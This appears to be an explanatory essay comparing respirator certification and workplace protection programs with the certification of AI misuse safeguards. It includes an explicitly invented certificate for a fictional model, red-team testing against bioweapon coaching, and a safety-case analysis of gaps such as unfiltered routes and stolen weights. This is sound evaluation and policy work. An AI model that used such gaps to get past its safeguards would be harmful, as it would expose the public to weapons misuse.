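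People do better when they only have to pick the right product. *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices Related to Mold Remediation Following Hurricane Ida* reports that 79 percent of 238 Louisiana residents who looked at a display of masks and respirators chose only NIOSH-approved respirators for mold cleanup. In a poll for Data for Progress' *Voters Want the U.S. to Provide Free N95 Masks*, 81 percent of likely US voters ranked N95s as the most effective. However, the National Academies' *Frameworks for Protecting Workers and the Public from Inhalation Hazards* (2022) concluded from a broad review that knowledge doesn't always predict use. In a pandemic survey by the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, two-thirds of Americans knew that N95s protect better than cloth masks, but only one in five wore one.

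### If nobody reads the fine print

A carefully worded exclusion can be useful even if only 2 percent of users look at the instructions, because not every wearer has to read it. In a US hospital, the person who runs the respiratory protection program can read the full label once and then choose respirators for thousands of employees. An inspector can also hold the employer to the fine print. The exclusion helps much less at home, where nobody runs a program, and Cummings and colleagues were studying people at home.

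For everyone else, NIOSH requires a short mark on the respirator itself. Szalajda (2008), in *Letter to All Respirator Manufacturers*, wrote on NIOSH's behalf that the existing marks didn't contain enough information to identify approved models. Occupational Health & Safety's *Respirator Exterior Markings* (2009) lists the five required items: the company, the word or logo "NIOSH", the approval number, the filter class and the model number. A nurse who takes a respirator from a drawer can check all five without the box.

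Staff can use the short mark without knowing what it means. If a hospital tells them to wear an N95 in a certain room, they only have to match three characters. P100 filters must be purple or magenta, so staff can recognize them without reading the label. Cummings and colleagues also suggested printing "nose" and "chin" on the respirator so that people put it on the right way up.

None of these surveys compared one label design with another, so they don't show how much the short mark helped people recognize an N95. News coverage during the pandemic may have helped more. The confusion over "surgical N95" also shows that a short mark can spread a false idea as efficiently as a true one.

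An AI certificate could use similar layers, with a short mark in the product, a one-page certificate for buyers and a full test report for specialists. However, a nurse reads a respirator label to protect herself, whereas a safeguard against weapons misuse protects members of the public who will never see its certificate, and the person who reads that certificate most closely might be looking for a way around the safeguard.

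An N95 can't detect oil in the air or a missing strap, but an AI service can check its own settings. A developer could program it to display the mark only while the certified filters are running, so that this condition would be met whenever the mark appeared, even if no one had read about it.

### A specimen certificate

The certificate below covers the misuse claim about a small group seeking help with a known pathogen. The model (Heron 3.1), its developer (Larkfield), the certifier (the Calder Institute) and the results are all invented. The right-hand column shows how a marketing department might word the same information, and much of that wording would be literally true.

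| Line | Certificate | Misleading version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short mark | Calder B-0042, Larkfield Heron 3.1, filter 7 | "Certified Bio-Safe AI" |
| Threat | A small group, none with more than an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, spends up to $15,000 and 200 hours on ordinary paid accounts to get coaching in laboratory techniques for a known pathogen | "Bioterrorism" |
| Version | Heron 3.1, release of October 14, 2026, at all reasoning settings, with filter 7 and account checks 2 | "The Heron family" |
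| Test | Calder designed and ran both parts in November 2026, and Larkfield paid. Part 1: 600 harmful requests, drawn at random from a pool that Larkfield had not seen. Part 2: 20 teams matching the threat, who knew how the safeguards work and had 200 hours each. Biologists judged whether a team had obtained usable coaching | "Independently tested by leading experts" |
| Pass mark | Public since August 2026: at most 2 harmful answers in part 1 and no successful team in part 2 | "Exceeds industry standards" |
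| Result | Part 1: 2 harmful answers in 600. With 95 percent confidence, the rate for such requests is below 1.1 percent. Part 2: no team succeeded. With 95 percent confidence, fewer than 14 percent of such teams would. Heron also refused 31 of 1,000 ordinary biology questions | "Blocks 99.7% of dangerous requests" |
| Conditions | Filter and account checks on; access only through Larkfield's own service; no further training of the model | "When used as intended" |
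| No protection | Anyone who obtains the model's weights can run it without the filter and account checks | "No system is perfect" |
| Not evaluated | Trained biologists; state programs; new pathogens; chemical weapons; cyberattacks; requests in languages other than English, Spanish and Mandarin; accuracy of answers | (Left out) |
| Expiry | May 31, 2027, or as soon as Larkfield changes anything on the version line | "Certified 2026" |
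| Report a failure | Calder's duty desk, 555-0142, at any hour. Calder's public register shows whether B-0042 is still valid | "Questions? Contact our sales team" |

The short mark identifies the certificate and is not a performance claim. A name like "Bio-Safe" would imply a use that nobody assessed, as "Flu Respirator" does. "N95" can be used as a performance claim because it refers to a public test with a known passing threshold. Until AI safeguards have similar classes, a certificate number that people can look up is less misleading than a descriptive name.

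The threat line describes an attempt by a certain kind of group because the testers imitated such an attempt. The term "bioterrorism" would also cover attempts by a state laboratory, and it would suggest that the safeguard prevents attacks. That claim would go as far beyond the evidence as taking "N95" to mean "prevents tuberculosis".

The version line limits the certificate to one configuration, as NIOSH's "only in the following configuration" does for respirators. It has to name the safeguards as well as the model, since Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are one trained model with different safeguards. A certificate for "the Heron family" could cover a version with a relaxed filter.

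Readers need the test line to see who ran the test and who paid for it. Payment by the maker doesn't disqualify a test; NIOSH charges makers $1,200 to run the N95 salt test, plus $200 for the application. Calder's test would cost far more. The budgets for its 20 teams total $300,000, not including pay for 4,000 hours of team time. Readers can't tell from the phrase "leading experts" whether the experts had an afternoon or a month, or whether Larkfield chose the questions.

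Calder published its pass mark before the test because a certifier that sets the mark afterward can pass anything. A claim that a system "exceeds industry standards" would mean little, because Stelling and colleagues found no measurable threshold for misuse safeguards in any of the twelve frameworks they graded.

"Blocks 99.7%" correctly reports that 598 of 600 requests were blocked, but it omits the uncertainty and counts single requests when the threat is a group that keeps trying. The result from the teams is more relevant and much weaker. A reader may reasonably find "fewer than 14 percent" alarming, since the test had only 20 teams. Lowering that figure to 1 percent would take about 300 teams with no successes, and $4.5 million for their budgets.

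The certificate includes refusals of ordinary questions for the same reason that NIOSH measures how hard it is to breathe through a respirator. Without that requirement, a maker could pass the filter test with a material almost as hard to breathe through as a sheet of plastic. A safeguard that refused every question containing the word "virus" might pass both parts of Calder's test, but customers would soon look for a way to switch it off.

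A customer or an inspector can check each condition. A condition such as "when used as intended" couldn't be checked, and it would let Larkfield decide after an accident what it had intended. The ban on further training corresponds to caution N, because training a model on new data can weaken its refusals even if the customer means no harm.

The exclusions take up two lines because cautions A and P are different kinds of statement. The filter and account checks can't help if the weights are stolen, just as a respirator's filter can't help in air without oxygen. Nobody knows whether they work against trained biologists, because Calder didn't test that. If the certificate listed both cases under "does not protect", a reader might assume that the safeguard is useless against biologists. If it listed both under "not evaluated", a reader might assume that the safeguard could still work on stolen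 weights.

Printing the exclusions gives attackers some help, because someone who learns that Calder didn't test Polish knows what to try next. But an attacker can try Polish with almost no effort anyway, while a Polish hospital that buys access has no easy way to discover the gap. It seems better to print the broad categories and keep the two requests that got through in a confidential annex.

The expiry line names an event as well as a date, because a new filter could suddenly make the test irrelevant. A label that said only "Certified 2026" would remain true even after that happened. Similarly, the NIOSH emergency approval in United States Mask's leaflet was to lapse when the government ended the emergency declaration.

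Double Wing's sample label lists the company's own telephone number. Calder's certificate lists the certifier's instead, because whoever finds a way past the filter may be a customer or researcher with no influence over Larkfield. If that person can reach only Larkfield's sales team, Larkfield may learn of the failure while the certificate stays in force and other customers keep relying on it.

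## From a certified device to a protected person or a safe deployment

NIOSH approves a respirator as it leaves the factory. Whether it protects a particular nurse also depends on how well it seals to her face, whether she wears it at the right moment, and how many bacteria are in the air. OSHA makes the employer responsible for these things.

### What OSHA adds to an approval

Under OSHA's respirator rule, employers must first keep the hazard out of the air as far as feasible, for example by enclosing a process or ventilating a room. They may rely on respirators only where that isn't feasible, or while they are installing those measures.

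An employer whose workers need respirators must assess the hazard, including how much of it workers would breathe in without protection. An employer who can't make a reasonable estimate must treat the air as immediately dangerous to life or health. That rules out N95s and requires a full facepiece with its own air supply, so the employer gains nothing by not measuring.

The employer then chooses a NIOSH-approved respirator by its *assigned protection factor*. A protection factor, like a fit factor, is the concentration outside the respirator divided by the concentration inside. The assigned factor is the level OSHA expects from a whole class of respirators in a well-run workplace. N95s and other half masks have a factor of 10, loose-fitting powered respirators 25, ordinary full facepieces 50, and the best self-contained breathing apparatus 10,000. Multiplying the factor by the legal exposure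 limit gives the highest concentration in which workers may use the device. The limit for silica dust is 50 micrograms per cubic meter, so an N95 is acceptable up to 500.

A half mask has an assigned protection factor of 10 whether its filter stops 95 percent or 99.97 percent of the test particles, which makes sense if most of the particles that get inside come in around the edge.

The calculation can't be done for tuberculosis, because OSHA has no exposure limit for the bacterium and measuring it in the air of a ward is difficult. In such cases OSHA tells employers to use the available information and professional judgment, which for hospitals has largely meant following CDC's criteria.

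A health professional reviews each worker's answers to a medical questionnaire and decides whether the worker can safely wear the respirator. The worker then takes a fit test in the same make, model, style and size of respirator they will use, and repeats it at least once a year. Employers must train workers annually, have them check the seal every time they put the respirator on, and keep anyone whose beard crosses the seal from wearing one. OSHA states that its protection factors hold only where the employer runs such a program continuously. The protection factor of 10 therefore depends on both the respirator and the program, but NIOSH's approval covers only the respirator.

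### The proposal to drop medical evaluation

In July 2025, OSHA proposed to stop requiring medical evaluations for workers who wear N95s, other disposable respirators or loose-fitting powered ones. Fit testing and training would still be required. OSHA wrote in *Amending the Medical Evaluation Requirements in the Respiratory Protection Standard* (2025) that it knew of no epidemiological study of whether the evaluations prevent harm from these devices. In one study of 5,569 evaluated workers, the evaluation led to restrictions for 1.3 percent and a refusal for 0.2 percent. N95 use also grew greatly during the COVID-19 pandemic, often without evaluations, and OSHA knew of no data showing harm to people with underlying conditions.

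Unions replied that missing data isn't proof of anything. *Respiratory Protections for Workers Under Threat* (2026), a page from the electrical workers' union UE, quotes the Steelworkers' complaint that OSHA is "guessing". The United Auto Workers pointed to 12-hour shifts in hot plants, where workers can't always take a break when breathing gets hard. The unions have a point, because OSHA concedes that the exercise studies it cites screened out unhealthy people, whom the evaluation is supposed to find. But the requirement's defenders haven't shown how much harm it prevents either.

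The requirement still stands. In April 2026, OSHA's advisory committee on construction voted five to four against going ahead with the proposal (Labor Department, 2026). *Hearing and Post-Hearing Procedures for OSHA's Proposed Deregulatory Rules* (Keeling, 2026) scheduled a public hearing for August 19 and 20. Twenty-seven Democratic lawmakers asked OSHA on October 29 to withdraw the proposal (*Lawmakers Urge OSHA to Reconsider Respiratory Protection Changes*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2026). At the start of December, UE expected that OSHA could put the change into effect in 2027.

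Many employers skip this step anyway. OSHA cites a NIOSH survey conducted soon after the current rule appeared in 1998. About half of the establishments surveyed may not have evaluated their workers. In a 2015 study, 14 percent of hospital workers in Illinois and 23 percent in Minnesota had not received an evaluation.

### Approved respirators that didn't fit

Medical evaluation protects workers from the strain of wearing a respirator, but protection from the hazard depends much more on fit. NIOSH's own researchers found that approval was a poor guide to fit. In *Simulated Workplace Performance of N95 Respirators*, Coffey, Campbell and Zhuang (1999) tested 21 approved models on 25 people with a range of face sizes. Each person put on each model four times, following the maker's instructions, and each time did exercises like those in a fit test.

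The filters let through an average of 0.01 to 1.85 percent of the particles in the room air, depending on the model. But when the researchers included leakage at the edge, 95 percent of wearers could expect a total of less than 33 percent to get through. For the worst model, that figure was 88 percent.

Coffey and colleagues then treated the first wearing as a fit test. They subtracted the share that came through the filter, excluded everyone whose remaining leakage exceeded a given limit, and looked at how the rest did on the other three wearings.

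| Largest leak allowed in the fit test | Fittings that passed | Total penetration that 95% of wearers stay below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fit test | All | 33% |
| 10% | 81% | 18% |
| 2% | 44% | 7% |
| 1% | 28% | 4% |

The 1 percent limit matches the fit factor of 100 that OSHA requires. At that limit, 17 of the 21 models fitted less than half of the panel. Three models fitted nobody, while the best fitted 20 of the 25 people. A hospital that bought only one approved model could therefore have chosen one that fitted most of its staff or none of them.

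The fit test improved the results by excluding people who failed, and its only benefit to them was showing that they needed another respirator model. The test limits leakage to 1 percent, while OSHA expects total penetration of no more than 10 percent at work. This margin is large because experts think leaks get much worse at work. Coffey and colleagues acknowledged that the 1 percent limit rests mostly on professional judgment.

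Manufacturers rejected NIOSH's findings on fit, arguing in Relias Media's *NIOSH charges wrong, say makers of N95s* that nobody outside NIOSH had used its method to judge respirators, and that fit, quality and performance at work are separate issues. The tested models are also decades old, and Coffey and colleagues warned that makers had since changed or replaced some of them. So the 28 percent shouldn't be read as a figure for today's N95s, but the wide spread between models that had all passed the same filter test is harder to dismiss.

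*Workplace protection factors for an N95 filtering facepiece respirator* (2007), a study in a steel foundry, partly supports the manufacturers. It reports 49 measurements on workers who had training and had passed a fit test. The geometric mean of their protection factors was 119, far above the assigned factor of 10, but individual results ranged from 5 to 753 even though all the workers wore the same N95 model. Qian and colleagues had estimated that N95 filters let through only 0.02 percent of the particle mass in a metal foundry, which would be a protection factor of 5,000. The foundries and respirators differed, but most of the iron that reached these workers probably leaked in around the edge of the respirator.

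Fit can also change with wear. *Respiratory Protection and Control of Tuberculosis in Health Care and Other Facilities* (Harber, Barnhart and colleagues, 2001) describes a small test in which four of the 12 people who passed with high-efficiency respirators failed after using them, probably because the respirators had lost their shape.

### Turning protection factors into infection risks

In 1997, Barnhart and colleagues estimated what these factors mean for a health care worker's chance of catching tuberculosis. Their starting point was research from the 1950s, in which Riley and colleagues had recorded how often nurses on tuberculosis wards became infected and used guinea pigs to detect infectious particles in ward air. According to the summary by Harber and colleagues, Barnhart's group calculated that under average conditions it would take 2,650 hours of unprotected exposure to produce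 one infection. (They counted an infection when a worker's skin test turned positive. Most infected people never fall ill.)

If infections occur at random at a constant rate, the risk over *t* hours with a device that cuts exposure by a factor *F* is

risk = 1 − exp(−t / (2,650 × F))

For 250 hours without protection, a rough figure for a whole career, this is 1 − exp(−0.094), or 9 percent. The other rows follow from the exposure reductions that Barnhart and colleagues used.

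| Protection | Exposure divided by | Risk over 250 hours | Infections per 1,000 workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 9.0% | 90 |
| Surgical mask | 2.4 | 3.9% | 39 |
| Disposable respirator similar to an N95 | 17.5 | 0.54% | 5.4 |
| Reusable mask with high-efficiency cartridges | 45 | 0.21% | 2.1 |
| Powered respirator | 238 | 0.04% | 0.4 |

On these figures, a surgical mask prevents more than half of the infections but leaves about seven times as many as the N95-like disposable respirator. Compared with no protection, the surgical mask prevents 51 infections per 1,000 workers. The disposable respirator prevents another 34, and the powered respirator only five more, so it is understandable that hospitals would settle for the N95 in most rooms. Where staff make patients cough, the air can hold far more bacteria than average, and a second modeling study, by Fennelly and Nardell,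 concluded that better respirators may be worthwhile there.

The protection factors are the least certain part of the calculation because they come from measurements with other particles. With OSHA's assigned factors of 10 and 25, the risk is 0.94 percent for an N95 and 0.38 percent for a loose-fitting powered respirator. The powered respirator is then 2.5 times as protective as the N95, instead of nearly 14 times.

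The table also assumes that workers wear the device for all 250 hours. Suppose a nurse spends 25 of them with patients who have undiagnosed tuberculosis, so she has no reason to wear a respirator. The share of the exposure that reaches her is 0.1 + 0.9/F, which is the leakage formula with unprotected hours in place of leaking air. Her risk is 1.4 percent with the N95-like respirator and 0.97 percent with the powered one, and even a perfect respirator would only reduce it to 0.94 percent. Harber and colleagues make the general point that a high protection factor can't compensate for a failing program.

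### What ended the hospital outbreaks

The best way to reduce those 25 hours is to diagnose patients sooner. The Institute of Medicine's *Tuberculosis in the Workplace* (2001) ranks prompt isolation first among the hospital controls, ventilation second and respirators last. In an appendix to that report, Harber and colleagues reviewed what happened in hospitals that used different combinations of the three.

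Three hospitals had tuberculosis outbreaks around 1990 and stopped them, although their staff did not all wear the same kind of mask. All three overhauled how they identified, isolated and treated patients. Jackson Memorial in Miami also made extensive engineering changes, while Grady Memorial in Atlanta and Cabrini in New York put exhaust fans in windows to keep air in the isolation rooms from flowing into the rest of the hospital. Staff at Jackson and Grady wore masks designed for particles smaller than a micrometer, while staff at Cabrini wore molded surgical masks.

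Two other New York hospitals introduced their measures in stages, which makes the results easier to interpret. At Columbia-Presbyterian, 10 percent of the junior doctors had been converting to a positive skin test. After the hospital tightened isolation and added isolation rooms, the figure was between 0 and 2 percent. The hospital replaced the doctors' surgical masks with fit-tested respirators only later. At St. Clare's, conversions fell from 20.7 percent in the first six months to between 3.2 and 6.2 percent in later six-month periods. The hospital changed its respirators several times, and the conversion rate didn't track those changes.

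A Chicago hospital had the opposite problem. It had given its staff high-efficiency respirators and fit tested them, but none of its isolation rooms met CDC's criteria, and it was slow to recognize and treat infectious patients. Drug-resistant tuberculosis spread, and 11 workers converted. Three of them had had no contact with the source patients, and one was a ward secretary who did no patient care and so had no reason to wear a respirator at her desk.

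All this evidence favors early isolation, but it doesn't show that N95s are unnecessary. The hospitals took these measures before N95s existed, mostly introduced several at once, and had few infections to count. One survey found no conversions among 52 doctors who had worn only surgical masks during 70 rotations at a Virginia tuberculosis facility with good ventilation and ultraviolet lights. With so few rotations, the true infection rate could still be as high as 4 percent per rotation.

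The hospital results are also compatible with Barnhart's model. If isolation cuts exposure to a tenth, the career risk of infection is 0.39 percent with a surgical mask and 0.05 percent with an N95-like respirator. The respirator still prevents most of the remaining infections, but among 500 workers the difference is about two infections against a fraction of one, spread over many years, which no hospital could have noticed. The same arithmetic suggests that surgical masks with good isolation (0.39 percent) can do slightly better than N95s without it (0.54 percent).

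### Trials of masks against N95s

Randomized trials can separate the effect of masks from that of other measures used at the same time, because staff in both groups work in the same conditions and only the mask differs. *Surface disinfection and protective masks for SARS‐CoV‐2 and other respiratory viruses* (Barbato, Bernardelli and colleagues, 2020) reviewed four such trials. All four counted influenza and other respiratory infections, so none is direct evidence about tuberculosis.

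In a trial by Loeb and colleagues, 23.6 percent of nurses with surgical masks and 22.9 percent of nurses with N95s caught influenza. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 8.8 percentage points in favor of N95s to 7.3 points against them. The trial is therefore consistent with N95s preventing more than a third of the cases that occur with surgical masks, or none of them.

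Radonovich and colleagues ran the largest trial, with 2,862 workers, many of whom took part in more than one flu season. Influenza rates were 8.2 percent in the N95 group and 7.2 percent in the other group, and the interval for the difference (−0.5 to 2.5 points) includes zero. The table in Barbato and colleagues' review reverses the two rates. The trial is fairly strong evidence that handing out N95s, as it did, doesn't prevent much influenza.

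The two trials by MacIntyre and colleagues had too few confirmed cases of influenza to compare the masks reliably (five against three in the first, one against three in the second). In the second trial, respiratory illness diagnosed from symptoms affected 17.1 percent of staff who wore surgical masks, 11.8 percent of those who wore N95s only for certain tasks, and 7.2 percent of those who wore them all the time. This pattern is what one would expect if N95s work and wearing time matters, but the staff knew what they were wearing, which can affect whether they report symptoms. The first trial found no clear difference in such illness, and the group whose N95s had not been fit tested did at least as well as the group with fit-tested ones.

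One likely reason that devices so different in the laboratory look so similar in the trials is that staff also catch influenza at home, on the bus and in the canteen. None of the trials had a control group to measure this. If four-fifths of infections happened where nobody wore either device, cutting infections at work by a factor of 2.4 with masks or 17.5 with N95s would leave 88 or 81 percent of all infections. The N95 group would have only 8 percent fewer cases than the mask group, too small a difference for Loeb's trial to detect. Staff may also have worn the N95s badly or taken them off too often. The trials can't separate these explanations because they compared policies of giving people a device. That comparison should matter to a hospital choosing a policy for flu season, but the laboratory measurements seem more relevant to a nurse about to enter a tuberculosis isolation room, where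 the exposure is known and she will wear the respirator throughout.

### A certified filter inside an AI deployment

Similarly, a certified AI model or filter is one part of a deployment. The deployment also includes every way people reach the model, the tools and data it can use, the staff who act on its answers, and whoever responds when something goes wrong.

A certificate for the model that the pharmacy uses to count tablets from photographs could report how often it miscounts on a standard set of pictures, but the pharmacy has its own camera, lighting and tablets. The pharmacy could run something like a fit test by photographing 300 trays and checking the model's counts against counts made by hand. It could repeat the test every year and whenever it changes the camera. It could also spread the tablets out so that they don't overlap. Like isolating a patient, this removes much of the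 hazard before the safeguard is needed, and it may well help more than a better model would.

For misuse, the developer is usually in the employer's position, because it controls the routes to the model. Suppose its certified filter stops 99 percent of the harmful requests that reach it, but 5 percent of all harmful requests arrive through an old interface that the engineers forgot to connect to the filter. Then 5.95 percent get through, and a perfect filter would reduce this only to 5 percent. The true figure could be much worse, because attackers, unlike bacteria, look for unprotected routes, and once they find the old interface they can send every request through it.

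Assigned protection factors are cautious figures that already allow for ordinary carelessness, and they would be useful for AI safeguards. Researchers can check these figures for respirators by sampling the air inside and outside a worker's facepiece. A developer can count the requests its filter blocked, but it often can't tell how many harmful ones got through, because those may be the ones that looked innocent. Until someone finds a way to measure how many get through in real use, such a figure for an AI safeguard would be mostly guesswork.

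### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British regulators have long required them for offshore oil platforms, among other things. The operator starts with a claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for a test, a calculation or a record to support it. The operator also has to explain why the smaller claims together establish the large one. A reviewer then looks for gaps. A certifier applies the same public test to every product, whereas the operator presenting a safety case chooses the argument and has to defend it.

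*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. In the example, the developer hires people to try to get past the safeguards and uses the results to estimate how much effort this takes. It then uses a quantitative model of how much the extra effort deters misuse to estimate the remaining risk. The developer keeps updating this estimate after release so that it can respond if attacks get easier. The argument therefore links a test of the safeguards to a claim about harm in the world, which no respirator approval does.

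The invented certificate for Larkfield's Heron 3.1 can show how much of such an argument a component certificate could support. Larkfield wants to argue that selling access to Heron adds very little to the risk of a biological attack. In the certification test, none of 20 teams without expert training obtained usable coaching for work with a known pathogen.

| Claim Larkfield needs | What the certificate contributes | Other evidence needed |
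| --- | --- | --- |
| Few untrained groups get coaching through ordinary accounts | Direct evidence: fewer than 14% would, with 95% confidence | Attacks that appeared after the test |
| Every route to Heron goes through the certified filter | None; the certificate assumes it | A full list of routes and automatic checks on each |
| Nobody steals the weights | None; the certificate excludes it | Security testing by outsiders |
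| Trained biologists gain little from Heron | None; Calder didn't evaluate it | A separate test with biologists |
| Larkfield closes new gaps quickly | None | Drills and records of past incidents, which an audit could check |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | One number for the calculation | Estimates of how many groups try and how much coaching helps them |

So the certificate can serve as evidence, as long as Larkfield runs Heron exactly as the certificate describes. OSHA similarly requires employers to use a respirator according to the terms of its approval. If Larkfield meets its condition, the reviewer can accept Calder's result without repeating the test and spend the time on the other five rows.

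The evidence may still be too weak. Suppose that 50 such groups a year would try to use Heron, and that usable coaching raises a group's chance of carrying out an attack by 4 percentage points. Both numbers are made up, and real ones would be very hard to obtain. Without safeguards, Heron would add 50 × 0.04, or two attacks a year. If at most 14 percent of groups get coaching, it would add at most 0.28 attacks a year, or roughly one every three and a half years. Few people would accept that. To get the bound down to one attack a century, Larkfield would have to show that fewer than 0.5 percent of groups succeed in getting coaching, which would take about 600 teams with no successes. Alternatively, it could look for good evidence that far fewer than 50 groups would ever try. A certificate alone would not show how much the risk depends on the number of attackers.

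In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people who produced the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the work as paperwork. An AI developer that wants to release its model has at least as strong a motive to argue for the answer it prefers. A component certificate can limit this a little, because Calder fixed the pass mark in advance and ran the test itself, so Larkfield can't pick the most favorable result. Larkfield still chooses its own evidence in the rows where the certificate contributes nothing, so a reviewer would do well to start there, with the list of routes to the model.

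## Keeping a certificate valid after the product or the world changes

Calder's certificate for Heron 3.1 describes the model as the institute tested it in November 2026. By spring, Larkfield may have retrained the model, or someone may have found a new way around its filter, and a reviewer then has to decide whether the certificate still holds. NIOSH faces the same question on a larger scale, with more than 9,000 active approvals according to its *About Respirator Approval Program* (2025).

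### Audits, alterations and revocations

Every year NIOSH checks respirators, or their paperwork, from each company that holds an approval. It can repeat the original approval tests on new units, some of which it buys on the open market. Auditors also visit the companies' facilities about every two years to inspect records and interview employees. According to the National Academies, these auditors have found changes to products or manufacturing that the maker never submitted to NIOSH.

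The maker does most of the routine checking. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 84—Approval of Respiratory Protective Devices*, the maker's quality control plan is part of the certificate. The maker must inspect every unit for defects that could put the wearer in immediate danger. For defects that reduce protection without the wearer noticing, it inspects samples, and the acceptable defect rate is 1 percent.

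NIOSH approves only complete respirators, not individual parts. To change an approved model, a manufacturer must apply for a modified certificate, and NIOSH decides whether the change needs new tests. In a 2007 notice, NIOSH warned that a minor change can significantly affect performance, even if the new part meets the same industry standards as the old one. Fitting a spare part takes a respirator outside its approval if NIOSH hasn't evaluated the two together, even if the part comes from the original manufacturer.

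The same applies to changes by the wearer. A nurse who knots the headbands for a tighter fit is no longer wearing the respirator that NIOSH approved. AIHA (2022), an association of workplace health specialists, reported that some makers nevertheless recommended such knots in their instructions, and that NIOSH failed to notice before approving the products.

When NIOSH finds a fault, it can warn users, stop sales, have the maker recall or repair the product, or revoke the approval. In April 2026 it warned that certain lots of one company's cartridges might shed fine carbon dust (AIHA's *Respirator User Notices Address Certain Filter Cartridges, SCBAs* (2026)). It revoked the approval of an N95 made by Plastikon in 2021 after an audit showed that the filter wasn't efficient enough, according to *NIOSH, FDA Cracking Down on N95s*. NIOSH can also revoke an approval without a failed test. AIHA's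 *NIOSH Revokes Seven Respirator Approval Numbers* (2022) reports that Honeywell lost seven approvals for poor control of design, labeling and quality management.

A respirator whose approval has been revoked still has "N95" printed on it. *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* (Moore, Greenawald and Cichowicz, 2025) therefore advises stockpile managers to keep checking NIOSH's public list. An AI service could stop displaying its mark as soon as the certifier withdraws it.

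The certifier can also stop working. On April 1, 2025, mass layoffs halted work at NIOSH's respirator laboratory, which was processing around 100 applications (Johnson (2025), in *NIOSH Approval of Respirators Alive and Well (After a Close Call)*). A former director of the laboratory told CNN that nothing was happening with investigations of approved products, according to ISHN's *With NIOSH Gone, Who Tests and Approves Respirators*. NIOSH has since resumed its audits, but a nurse looking at her respirator during the gap could not have seen that they had stopped. Calder's register should therefore list a certificate as valid only if Calder has recently confirmed it, so that its certificates would lapse if Calder closed.

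### A label that went stale

A label can become wrong even if the product stays the same. When the federal government started its respirator certification program in 1972, it calculated a maximum concentration for each type of chemical cartridge by multiplying the exposure limit at the time by ten, the protection factor of a half mask. NIOSH put these maximums on the labels. In 1989, new OSHA exposure limits took effect, and the labeled maximums for ammonia, chlorine and sulfur dioxide no longer matched them.

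Suppose the legal limit for a gas falls from 1 ppm to 0.5 ppm. A worker who trusts a label that allows use at 10 ppm still inhales about 1 ppm, which is now twice the limit, even though the cartridge works as well as before.

In February 1990 NIOSH decided to remove the figures from the labels, and warned users that cartridges with the old labels were still in use. In *Use of Chemical Cartridge Respirators*, a memo to OSHA's regional offices, Shepich (1990) pointed out that removing the figures could also cause overexposure, because many organic vapors have no adequate warning smell. OSHA replaced the figures with a rule that workers could use an organic vapor cartridge only up to the lowest of 1,000 ppm, ten times the current exposure limit, or the concentration immediately dangerous to life or health.

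The rule lasted better than new numbers would have. A federal court struck down the 1989 limits in 1992, so labels reprinted to match them would soon have been out of date again. Caution C on an N95's label likewise refers to whatever maximum concentrations regulators have set.

An AI certificate should likewise separate what the certifier measured from judgments that depend on conditions outside the test. Calder found that none of its 20 teams obtained usable coaching. Whether that makes Heron safe enough also depends on how many groups are trying and what they could get from other models, both of which can change without affecting the measurement. The word "acceptable" therefore belongs in Larkfield's safety case, which the company can update, and not on the certificate.

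### False claims of approval

Some products never had the approval their sellers claim. NIOSH's *Understanding Counterfeit and Misrepresented Respirators* defines a counterfeit as a copy of a real approved model, and a misrepresented respirator as any other product falsely sold as approved. A buyer can detect an invented approval number by looking it up, but a careful counterfeiter can copy a genuine one.

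"N95" and "NIOSH Approved" are registered certification marks, which gives NIOSH stronger legal grounds for acting against sellers who misuse them. NIOSH's *eNews* (2026) reported in January that the institute had investigated 4,163 suspect online listings and found 1,245 of them fraudulent. NIOSH flagged 260 of the fraudulent listings on well-known marketplaces, which led to 189 removals. By August, more than 1,000 listings covering more than 36,000 items had been removed since January 2025, according to NIOSH (2026).

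NIOSH warns that such products may not protect the wearer as advertised. They can also be hard to spot. AIHA (2025) describes a NIOSH report with pictures of fraudulent parts that closely resemble the genuine ones.

A customer who buys access to "Heron 3.1" from a reseller can't tell which model is answering. Larkfield could attach a digital signature to every answer from its certified service, and a reseller running a different model couldn't forge it. The signature would prove that the answer came from Larkfield, but Calder would still have to audit the service to check whether the certified filter was on.

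### Foreign respirators in 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US hospitals couldn't get enough N95s. The FDA temporarily authorized respirators whose makers claimed they met similar standards from seven other jurisdictions, including China and the European Union, and OSHA relaxed its enforcement. On April 3, 2020, the FDA issued a separate authorization for Chinese products, and its list soon included nearly 90 manufacturers.

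NIOSH began testing these imports a week later, using a shortened version of its salt test. *Respiratory Protection in a Time of Crisis* (Andrews, Powers and colleagues, 2021) reports 356 tests, each on at least ten respirators of one model.

| Result | Tests | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every unit above 95 percent efficiency | 139 | 39% |
| Some units above and some below | 93 | 26% |
| Every unit below 95 percent | 124 | 35% |

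In one set of ten respirators of the same model, efficiency ranged from 5 to 92 percent.

These figures don't show how bad the imports were overall, because the hospitals, employers and agencies that requested the tests chose the samples and may have sent the products they trusted least. NIOSH also couldn't verify that the products had met the foreign standards. But the wide range of results within single models suggests that many factories had poor quality control. If one respirator from such a factory tests well, the next one in the box may not, which is why NIOSH inspects factories as well as respirators.

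The FDA removed many of the products from its list in May 2020, partly because of NIOSH's results, and revoked the authorization for imported respirators in 2021 (Andrews, Kiederer and Casey, 2022, *Understanding Filtering Facepiece Respirators*). A government that has to accept another country's AI certificates in a hurry could copy the better parts of this response by starting its own spot tests immediately, publishing the results, and removing products that fail.

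### Forty respirators from each lot

Many stockpiled respirators are past the shelf life their makers set. NIOSH doesn't require a shelf life, but if the maker sets one, the approval ends with it. Makers can set this date very cautiously. Moore and colleagues report that 98 percent of the stockpiled respirators in one NIOSH study still met the agency's performance requirements at 5 to 12 years old.

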